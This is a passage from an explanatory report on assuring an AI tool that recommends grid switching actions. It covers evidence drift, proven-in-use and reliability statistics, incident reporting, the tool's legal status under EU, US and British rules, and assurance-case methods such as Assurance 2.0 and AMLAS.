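Evidence from any of these stages can become outdated, even if the tool doesn't change. Suppose households in town B install solar panels that produce 40 megawatts at noon, and the substation meter measures only the town's net load. A reading of 60 megawatts used to mean that the town was consuming 60 megawatts, but now it can mean that the town is consuming 100 and producing 40. With C's load at 210 megawatts, the flow from A to B is 110 either way, within the limit of 120. The tool's input at noon is the same as before, but the grid is much closer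 to an overload. If a cloud covers the town, the net load rises to 100 megawatts and the flow to 137.

Data centres have changed the grid in a similar way. On 22 July 2026 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led many of them to switch to backup power. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) puts the lost load at roughly 3,000 megawatts, while *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) gives 3,800 and reports that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. NERC (2026) had already warned that planning studies did not predict the losses of computing load it had analysed since 2022. A tool trained on older records would have learned that load mostly stays connected during a fault.

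Changes to sensors and software also cause drift. A technician may install a replacement meter backwards, so that it reports a flow from A to B as a flow from B to A. A supplier's update can change the tool's outputs overnight, even if the grid hasn't changed.

Engineers can look for drift in the inputs by comparing this month's loads with those in the test archive, in the recommendations by counting how often the tool finds no action, or in the results by comparing the flows it predicted with the flows measured after each switch. Input checks give the earliest warning but have the weakest connection to safety. A mild winter may shift every load figure while making the grid easier to run, and the solar panels in town B created a danger without changing the noon reading.

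PJM's experience shows that operators need staff and procedures to respond to the problems that monitoring detects. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) recall that the average weekday peak load fell by 10.4% between March and May 2020, during the pandemic. They write that it can be hard to tell when a drop in a model's performance requires retraining or a return to backup systems, and that alarms help only if staff are available to respond. PJM had built a dashboard to flag unusual bids in one of its markets, but had no dedicated staff to watch it and no procedure for acting on an anomaly, and changes in the market data broke the displays.

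Too many alarms make this worse. If a dashboard tracks 50 measures and each has a 5% weekly chance of a false alarm, staff will get two or three false alarms a week on average. Ofgem lists limited real-time monitoring of AI performance among the likely challenges in Britain's energy sector.

### "It has run for years without trouble"

Suppose the supplier says that the switching tool has run for five years at another company without trouble. Five years at 20 demands a day is 36,500 demands, for which the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 12,000. That could be enough for the safety claim if the model stayed the same throughout and engineers recalculated every recommendation. The recalculation is necessary because most harmful switching actions never cause an outage. If the supplier updated the model every month, the current version has faced only about 600 demands, which gives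 a limit of one in 200.

Safety standards accept some arguments of this kind, called "proven in use", under strict conditions. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software must be exactly the same, down to the binary file, and have a long record of use, such as a year or more. Retraining an AI model breaks the first condition. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, add that the environments must be similar, that users must be able to observe failures and must record them all, and that each unit's time in use must be recorded. They say that even fixing a bug usually turns a component into a different one.

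One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that it had completed about 50,000 treatments before the first accident. By the 3/n rule, that record supported only the claim that the accident rate was below about one in 17,000 treatments. By January 1987 there had been six accidents in roughly 100,000 treatments, or about one in 17,000. So the clean record was never good evidence that the machine was safe enough to treat thousands of patients.

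One of the Therac-25's faults was in the software from the start, but it appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Control-room operators will also get quicker with the switching tool, and may start asking it for help in situations they used to handle themselves.

### When a record transfers

An old version's record can support confidence in a new version if there is good reason to think that the new one is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence it can support. In one example, an assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The assessor's doubts of 1% and 10% add up to 11%. In the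 worst case, the new version fails on every demand if either doubt is correct, so its expected failure probability could be as high as 0.11 before any tests.

A short test lowers the worst case considerably. It falls to 0.005 after ten demands without a failure, and to about 0.001 after 1,000. Further tests hardly reduce it, because the assessor has claimed only that the old version fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the new one might be no better than that. To support a claim of one in 10,000, the company would need stronger evidence about the old version. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's estimated reliability as a cautious starting point for the new one. As tests without failures accumulate, this gives an over-optimistic result even if the new version is certainly better.

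They expect the same mathematics to apply when a company moves unchanged software to a new site that it believes is no more demanding. That belief can be wrong. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4 software, which Schäbe and Braband assume worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions between 1988 and 2003. But Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, and the software crashed on the rocket's first flight in 1996.

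For the switching tool, a similar site would have a similar layout, share of solar power and number of days with three lines out. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that speakers at an industry panel in July 2026 recommended validating AI separately for each use and each balancing authority (the organisation that keeps generation and load equal in an area). Khuhro works for OATI, which sells such tools. He reports that OATI's AI agents at the California grid operator analyse more than 500 outage requests a night in under eight minutes, but gives no figure for the problems they miss.

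### Ten years to notice a doubling

Suppose the company expects one serious failure a year and wants to know if the rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Schäbe and Braband justify using this distribution for rare software failures in a stable environment.

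Over ten years, the company expects 10 failures at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it raises the alarm at 16 or more, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9% and the chance of detecting a doubling is 84%. With nine years of records, the company has to set the alarm at 15, and the chance of detection is 79%, just short of the target. The company therefore needs about ten years of records, and the supplier may have replaced the model 120 times by then.

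Large changes can be detected much sooner. If the failure rate rose tenfold, an alarm set to go off at four failures in one year would detect the change 99% of the time. Ten similar companies could also detect a doubling by pooling one year of records, provided they all used the same version of the system and counted failures the same way.

### Near misses and other early signs

More frequent events can give an earlier warning. If the power-flow program normally blocks 50 recommendations a year, a doubling would show up in about ten weeks by the same calculation. Prediction errors give a warning even sooner. Suppose the tool's predicted line loads are right on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If they become one point too low on average, about 25 switching actions would reveal the change with the same error rates.

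It is hard to know whether these signs predict serious failures, and evidence from other industries is mixed. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that less serious incidents helped predict deaths. But BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can reduce them without making an explosion less likely.

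A near miss is informative about a serious failure that would happen in the same way. The number of recommendations that the power-flow check blocks because they would overload a line is a good sign of how often the tool makes that mistake. But the check doesn't block harmful actions caused by a wrong line rating, so the count excludes them. The count can also fall because the check has stopped working properly. Similarly, operators may override fewer recommendations because the tool has improved or because they have stopped reading them.

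The company can test its indicators by introducing known faults in a simulator, such as a wrong rating or a missing sensor, and seeing which counts change. It should also divide each count by the number of demands, because a stormy month will produce more near misses even if the tool is no worse. No one yet knows whether blocked switching recommendations predict blackouts, and finding out would take years of comparable logs from many companies.

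### Would an incident report mention the AI?

In the United States, utilities report major disturbances to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417, in some cases within an hour. NERC's standard EOP-004 also requires North American companies to report events above certain thresholds, usually by the end of the next business day. For larger companies, one threshold is the loss of 300 megawatts of firm load for 15 minutes. NERC and the companies analyse selected events, and NERC publishes some of the results. NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) announced one such review, on how cryptocurrency mines respond to voltage dips.

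These reviews can be very detailed. Power Magazine summarises one about a 2024 disturbance in which protection correctly cleared six faults, each within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it. Most of the lasting loss happened on the third voltage dip, when the customers' own protection and controls disconnected the load. Investigators who can reconstruct this could also reconstruct a bad AI recommendation, if they knew to look for one and the company had kept the logs.

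The forms give them little reason to look. Recent versions of DOE-417 list causes such as equipment failure, weather, cyber events and operator action, but not AI. If an operator followed the switching tool's advice and caused an outage, the company could truthfully tick "operator action". The tool would appear in the report only if someone mentioned it in the written description.

Britain divides incident reporting among several systems. Companies must report certain injuries and supply interruptions under safety rules. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations, they must also report incidents affecting important computer systems within 72 hours. Bad advice from a tool that is working as designed may not count as such an incident. Large power cuts lead to fuller investigations. After more than a million customers lost power on 9 August 2019, the system operator, Ofgem and a government-led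 committee each published a report.

European transmission operators classify disturbances on a common scale from 0 to 3, and expert panels investigate the most serious, as one did after the Iberian blackout. The scale also covers some breaches of N-1 and losses of control-room tools, so it is a better measure of the switching tool's failures than a count of blackouts. But it classifies events by their effects on the grid, so a breach caused by AI advice can look like any other. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI, but a recommendation that a safeguard blocked would not normally qualify.

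The data-centre events of 2024 and 2026 are well documented, but they involved electricity demand from computing, not the use of AI to operate the grid. Even if no report blamed AI, that would be weak evidence of safety. If AI had contributed to five incidents, and each had a 10% chance of a report identifying AI's role, there would be a 59% chance that no report identified it. Regulators could make the records more informative by asking whether an AI tool was in use, which version it was, and what it recommended.

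### What to renew after an update

An update doesn't make all the earlier evidence useless, but the company has to work out which parts still apply. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a reliability claim should name the version and the conditions of use, and should state when changes in the service, its use or its measurement require a new assessment. For the switching tool, this could lead to the following rules:

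| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that usually still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results, any proof about the model, shadow results, and operators' catch rate if the errors look different | Tests of relays and work-permit checks |
| New solar farms, data centres or lines | Choice of test cases, simulator validation, operating conditions | Tests of software response time and logging |
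| New sensors or line ratings | Data checks, and power-flow results that used the old values | Operator training on how to reject advice |
| New screen layout or staffing | Operators' catch rate and response time | Tests of the model alone |
| More authority for the tool | Tests of the backup controller, and results under the new pattern of demands | Results for actions and conditions that stay the same |
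| New definition of a harmful recommendation | A recount of old results from the logs | The recorded inputs and outputs |

A supplier's list of repaired faults does not justify skipping these steps. In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years lowers it by 0.2. An update that repairs one fault can therefore improve a tool more than an update that repairs a hundred, and either could introduce a new fault.

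Comparing the old and new versions can save a lot of work. Suppose engineers run both on 30,000 representative demands and get the same recommendation every time. By the 3/n rule, the versions differ on no more than about one demand in 10,000. If the old version's upper limit for harmful recommendations was also one in 10,000, the new version's is one in 5,000 (with at least 90% confidence), because it can be harmful only where the old one was harmful or where the two differ. The engineers can make this comparison without knowing the correct recommendation for any demand. If the versions differ on 300 demands, the engineers can begin by recalculating those 300.

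Comparing two versions of the system on the 30,000 old demands works only if those demands still resemble the ones the grid produces. After a large data centre connects, the two versions can agree on every old demand and both be wrong about the new ones.

The company also has to decide what the tool may do while engineers renew the evidence. If the contract requires notice of updates, the engineers can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one stays in service. An urgent security repair may not leave time for this. In that case, the company can install the update and reduce the tool's authority, for example by limiting an automatic tool to giving advice again, or by turning off its recommendations on days with three lines out.

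## When does assurance evidence show that the law is met?

Engineers renew their evidence after an update to find out whether the switching tool is still safe. After an accident, a regulator or judge will want to know whether the company did what a particular law required. A document can therefore be important legally even if engineers learn very little from it, and a good test report can have no legal value.

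Conformity with a standard can have three different legal effects:

- It can create a presumption of compliance, which means that the authority has to treat a product as lawful unless it can show a breach. The EU's AI Act gives this effect to certain European standards.
- It can be evidence of reasonable care. A court considers it along with everything else and may still find that the company should have done more. American negligence law works this way.
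- It can have no formal effect. A US grid operator that breaks a mandatory reliability standard has broken it whether or not it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### When energy AI is high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Under point 2 of Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The switching tool's supplier would be the "provider", which has most of the duties, and the transmission company would be the "deployer".

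The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, set out how the Commission reads these words. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that under the draft a system is high-risk only if the company using it is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small local network.

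Deciding what counts as a safety component is harder. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July. According to its recitals, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify.

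The switching tool fits both descriptions because it protects lines from overheating and saves money. A supplier that wants to avoid the Act's duties therefore has a reason to mention only the savings. But a system's purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's sales material, so the duties could still apply if a brochure promises fewer blackouts.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help site, leave it unclear which systems are high-risk. One high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. Yet the Commission excludes a very similar system because a human operator checks the anomalies. It also excludes a tool that warns a control room of a coming outage, because the warning is one precaution among several and the tool can't act by itself.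 According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, however, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification under the draft guidelines.

The advisory version of the switching tool could fall on either side of this line. The later version would be harder to exclude because it would act on the grid to prevent damage, with no operator in between. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft also allows a system to count as a safety component solely because its failure would endanger people or property. A tool that could put voltage on a line where a crew is working would easily meet that test. But the draft predates the amended definition, so a supplier should check its tool against the definition first. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy expected final guidelines by the end of 2026, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted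 them by early December.

A tool outside the high-risk category can still do harm. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could disrupt the electricity supply, but it doesn't classify systems that make such forecasts as high-risk because it sees no direct link between them and the harm.

### What a high-risk supplier must show

Article 9 requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that the supplier has set in advance, such as one harmful recommendation in 10,000 demands. The Act doesn't specify a figure, so another supplier could choose one in 1,000 if it could justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

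Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The article doesn't require measuring how many harmful recommendations operators catch.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the system's surroundings, such as a wrong line rating.

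In the infrastructure category, Article 43 lets the supplier assess its own system against all these requirements. The supplier checks its quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, and no outside body has to examine the tool. A CE mark on the switching tool would therefore be a supplier attestation, though a stronger one than most, because a supplier that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

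### A presumption with most of its standards missing

Harmonised standards are meant to give words such as "appropriate" a technical meaning. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system conforming to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard gains this effect only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

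So far, one standard, EN 18286, seems to have reached that stage. It covers the supplier's quality management system. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became a harmonised standard.

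EN 18286 mainly helps suppliers with Article 17, on quality management, according to the Estonian standards body EVS. But the European Commission's request for standards describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. A supplier that follows EN 18286 therefore has good evidence that it has the required procedures, but little or no presumption that its tool is accurate, robust or easy to oversee. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption, because that standard is not harmonised under the Act.

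The other standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May, as did drafts on logging and cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 for logging. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to the Official Journal. If the logging standard takes as long, its presumption of conformity would begin around the end of August 2027.

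These delays were one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A company that calls its switching tool "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 is therefore referring to duties that don't yet apply.

Some tools may be exempt from the duties for much longer. McCann FitzGerald explains that the duties don't apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that updates its model every month will probably argue that no single update is a significant change. That argument could be legally correct even though each update makes the earlier test results less applicable. A company could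 therefore lawfully run a much-changed tool that nobody has assessed under the Act.

The company can still ask for more in its contract. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines allow a buyer to require compliance with the high-risk rules in its procurement documents without revealing whether it is a critical entity.

### North American grid rules

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that own and operate the main grid, whatever tools they use. The standards become mandatory once FERC approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards require a transmission operator to assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes and to act when a line exceeds its limits. An operator that misses an overload breaks the same rule whether the cause was a crashed AI tool or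 human error.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the computers involved. One of them, CIP-013, requires a company to have a plan for managing security risks when it buys equipment and software for larger control centres and other important sites. The plan has to cover how suppliers will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company will verify that software is genuine, and how it will control suppliers' remote access.

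CIP-013 requires a company to carry out its plan, but a note in the standard excludes the actual terms of a contract and the supplier's performance under it from that requirement. A company can therefore comply by asking a supplier to report vulnerabilities, even if the supplier refuses, or agrees and then fails to do so. The standard also covers only security, so it does not address a genuine update that recommends overloading a line.

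Whether the CIP standards apply to the switching tool itself depends partly on whether its failure or misuse would harm the operation of the main grid within 15 minutes. The later version could open breakers by itself, so it would almost certainly meet this condition. It would be safer to assume that the standards also apply to the advisory version. The company might argue that an operator and a power-flow check stand between that version and the grid, but an operator can carry out a bad recommendation well within 15 minutes.

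The main federal action of 2026 on AI and the grid was about data centres. On 16 July, six days before the fault in Northern Virginia, FERC directed NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other computational loads (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*, 2026). NERC had already planned an alert at its highest level for 4 May, with essential actions on modelling, studying and protecting these loads (NERC, *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry*, 2026). NERC has also committed to filing its first new or modified standards by 31 December 2026 (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026).

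As of early December 2026, neither FERC nor NERC seems to have issued a mandatory standard on AI in control rooms. Even full compliance with the new rules on data centres would provide no evidence about a utility's switching tool.

### British duties

Transmission companies in Great Britain need a licence. The licence and the industry codes made under it require a company to plan and operate its network to a national security standard, which includes the British version of the N-1 rule. A company can therefore break its licence by following a recommendation that leaves the grid unable to withstand a fault covered by the standard, even if the fault never happens.

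Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching a licence condition. Its guidance on AI adds no legal requirements, and the law prevails where the two conflict. The guidance states that using AI neither excuses nor mitigates a breach. But Ofgem may consider a company's adherence to standards and frameworks when it assesses compliance, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can have some value as evidence, though it does not create a presumption of compliance.

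Taking part in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, where companies discuss an actual or hypothetical use of AI with a panel of experts, has even less legal effect. The company could learn a lot from the panel's questions, but Ofgem states that participation implies neither authorisation nor endorsement, and that participants remain responsible for their own compliance.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 also require the company to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the computer systems on which essential services depend. A supplier's security certificate helps show that the company chose the supplier carefully, but the company remains responsible for how it connects the tool to its network.

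For risks to people, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), that phrase means a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose an extra check on work permits lowers the chance of the tool contributing to a death from one in 1,000 a year to one in 10,000, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is 0.0009 × £2 million, or £1,800 a year. A check costing £5,000 a year is probably still required, because that is less than three times the benefit, but one costing £200,000 a year probably isn't.

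If the company is prosecuted, the burden of proof is unusual. The company has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A certificate shows what the company did, but the court will also want to know which further precautions the company considered and why it rejected them. (Nuclear sites have a licensing system of their own.)

### Montana and Texas

Some American states mention AI frameworks in their laws. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to critical infrastructure that an AI system controls "in whole or in part". After a company deploys such a system, it must develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account the latest NIST framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. The Act therefore doesn't require a policy when the company is deciding whether the system is safe enough to use.

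MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the bill originally required the company to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement. If a line were overloaded, that ability would matter far more than a policy.

The remaining requirements are easy to satisfy. The company has to consider a framework but doesn't have to conform to it, and the Act sets no penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts, so a utility might argue that its CIP-013 plan is enough, even though such a plan need not mention wrong recommendations. The Act also misnames the ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", and the error remains in the published code.

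It is also unclear whether the Act covers the advisory version of the switching tool. To be covered, the AI must make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one, but the Act doesn't define the term. The Act also excludes software that gives recommendations in natural language under an acceptable use policy. A supplier might try to use this exclusion by adding a chat window.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bars courts from holding a company liable if the company both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework is not enough for this defence if the company did not find the violation itself.

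The defence also covers only violations of the same chapter, so the utility can't use it against a negligence claim. The chapter bans uses such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves or deliberate unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't cover an accidental power cut. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the chapter, so a factory owner who loses a day's production can't sue under it. NERC's standards also apply in Texas, and the state defence doesn't affect them.

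### When everybody follows the same bad practice

Companies accused of negligence often argue that they did what others in their industry do. An American appeals court considered this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time.

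Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Industry custom was evidence of reasonable care, but the court made the final decision.

The case matters for AI standards because a standard often records what an industry already does. If every certified utility relied on its tool without checking line ratings, a certificate would show only that a company was no worse than the others. A court could still ask whether a cheap and effective check was available. Grid AI is new and has few settled customs, so companies have even less reason to expect custom to protect them.

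In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose engineers need two hours to check each of 500 line ratings, at $100 an hour. The check costs $100,000. If a wrong rating has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $10 million, the expected loss is $200,000, and leaving out the check is negligent. Courts rarely have such clear figures, and P is especially hard to estimate for a new tool. The British duty is stricter about harm to people, because a company can't stop at the point where cost and benefit are equal.

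In practice, American utilities have more protection than tug owners did. Their supply terms often limit their liability for ordinary negligence, so a customer may have to prove gross negligence. A certificate is more useful against a claim of gross negligence than one of ordinary negligence, because a company that seriously tried to follow a recognised standard is less likely to seem reckless.

### After an outage

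Suppose somebody enters 320 megawatts as the limit for the line from A to C in the three-line network, when the true limit is 200. The tool recommends opening the line from B to C to relieve the line from A to B. The power-flow program uses the same network model, so the action passes its check, and the operator approves it. The flow from A to C rises from 170 to 210 megawatts. The line overheats and sags into a tree, its relay disconnects it, and town C loses its supply.

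The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its supplier conforms to EN 18286. The table sets out, for each place, how far this evidence would show that the law was met if the outage happened there after the EU's high-risk duties had begun.

| Authority | Company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supplier's conformity with EN 18286 | More useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | No presumption | Supports the supplier's case on quality management, but not on accuracy | Tests of the tool with wrong ratings |
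| NERC or FERC | No defence to a breach | No defence to a breach | Records of how the company set and checked its ratings |
| Ofgem | Something it may consider | Something it may consider | Evidence that the company met its licence conditions |
| British criminal court, on safety | Some evidence of good practice | Some evidence that the company chose its supplier carefully | Proof that further precautions were not reasonably practicable |
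| American civil court | Evidence of care, which the court may reject | Evidence of the supplier's care | The cost and availability of a ratings check |
| Montana | Helps to show that the company considered a framework | Little | The company's risk management policy |
| Texas attorney general | Irrelevant, because the state's AI law does not ban accidental outages | Irrelevant for the same reason | None needed under that law |

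NERC's investigators might not need to examine the AI. A separate reliability standard, FAC-008, requires companies to rate their lines by a documented method, and the false limit of 320 megawatts could violate that standard by itself. The certificate might help the company show that it has a good compliance programme, which can reduce a penalty. The company's CIP-013 records would be irrelevant, because nobody attacked the software.

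In the EU, the supplier and the company would probably blame each other. The wrong rating came from the company, and the AI Act makes deployers responsible for the relevance of the input data they control. But wrong ratings are foreseeable, so the authority could ask why the supplier's risk assessment had not dealt with them. The authority could also conclude that the advisory tool was never high-risk, in which case neither EN 18286 nor Articles 9, 14 and 15 would decide the matter.

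Good records can also hurt the company. Suppose that two years earlier, the risk register it kept for the ISO/IEC 42001 audit had listed wrong line ratings as a serious risk and proposed a ratings check, but set no date for it. The auditor may have accepted the entry as a sign that the company was managing its risks. The same entry would show a court that the company knew about the danger and had identified a cheap precaution but had not taken it.

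## How can partial evidence be combined into a case for safety?

The risk register in the last example listed wrong line ratings as a danger, but this did not affect the decision to keep using the switching tool. An assurance case connects such doubts to decisions. It states a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that the evidence is good enough, the assumptions behind that argument, and the known reasons to doubt it.

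A very small case might claim that the check engineers use to judge the tool's test results recognises harmful recommendations. The evidence is that the check gave the right verdict on 500 of them last year. The argument assumes that the definition of "harmful" has not changed, but the company has since added voltage limits to it, so the 500 verdicts are no evidence that the check recognises voltage problems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a similar example and conclude that the old result has no value until somebody finds out what has changed.

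### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby trace structured safety cases back to the 1970s, and Assurance 2.0 is their stricter version. In many safety cases, the sub-claims make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. A company might argue that an action is safe because it overloads no line, leaves the grid able to survive the next fault and endangers no crew. That conclusion follows only if the action can't do harm in any other way. Bloomfield and Rushby would require the company to state this as a separate claim and support it with evidence. An engineer looking for that evidence would probably notice that the list omits voltage.

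They also want precise claims. Almost any tool can eventually pass 30,000 tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The claim should therefore be that the tool handled 30,000 successive demands without a failure, and that nobody observed any other failures.

Evidence has weight, in their account, only if it would be less likely to exist if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

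[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. The result is near 0 for weak evidence, close to 1 for strong evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the earlier example, 98% of safe companies and 70% of unsafe ones had a written fallback plan, so the plan scores 0.17. A live drill that 98% of safe companies and 20% of unsafe ones would pass scores 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures, because rough judgements of low, medium or high are enough to expose evidence that any company could produce.

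A defeater is a specific reason why a safety case might be wrong. It may undermine the evidence, for example if the tests used an old version of the tool, or it may contradict the claim, for example if the logs contain a harmful recommendation. The team has to show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case to address it, or record it as a residual doubt that somebody has knowingly accepted.

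The list of defeaters is hard to turn into a measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts how many defeaters a team has resolved, such as 18 out of 20. But the remaining two may be the important ones, and a team could raise its score by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. It found that the method sets no threshold for how much confidence is enough, so decision-makers have to choose one.

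Confidence in the separate claims also has to be combined. If the claims are independent and together guarantee the conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. Otherwise they add up the doubts about each claim, which is more cautious. They cite a review of 12 other proposals for calculating confidence, all of which could give implausible results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since presented a new method.

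### A method for machine-learning components

Assurance 2.0 can apply to any engineered system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method specific to machine learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and provides a ready-made argument pattern for presenting it.

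The second stage turns a safety requirement into something engineers can measure. In one of the York examples, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For the switching tool, "do not overload a line" might become a rule that the tool may underestimate the load on the busiest line by no more than two percentage points.

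The requirement can be less demanding if a conventional component provides a second layer of protection, as the power-flow check does for the switching tool. A human reviewer can also provide this layer, but Hawkins and colleagues want developers to allow for automation bias when they decide how much protection the reviewer adds.

The York method covers only the machine-learning component. It assumes that somebody has already decided how much risk is acceptable and given the component the right safety requirements. If those requirements omit the N-1 rule, the method could produce a flawless case for a tool that leaves towns with one supply route. It also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues expect its parts on requirements and data to be the most useful for reinforcement learning, which many switching agents use.

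*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. A complete case has 34 pieces of evidence. No equivalent for a grid control room seems to have been published. The transmission company couldn't write one alone, because the supplier controls the data and the training.

### Functional safety standards

Engineers had ways of combining different kinds of evidence long before machine learning. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting off a burner when the pressure gets too high. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), with a range of failure rates for each:

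| Level | If needed at most once a year: chance of failure per demand | If needed more often: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

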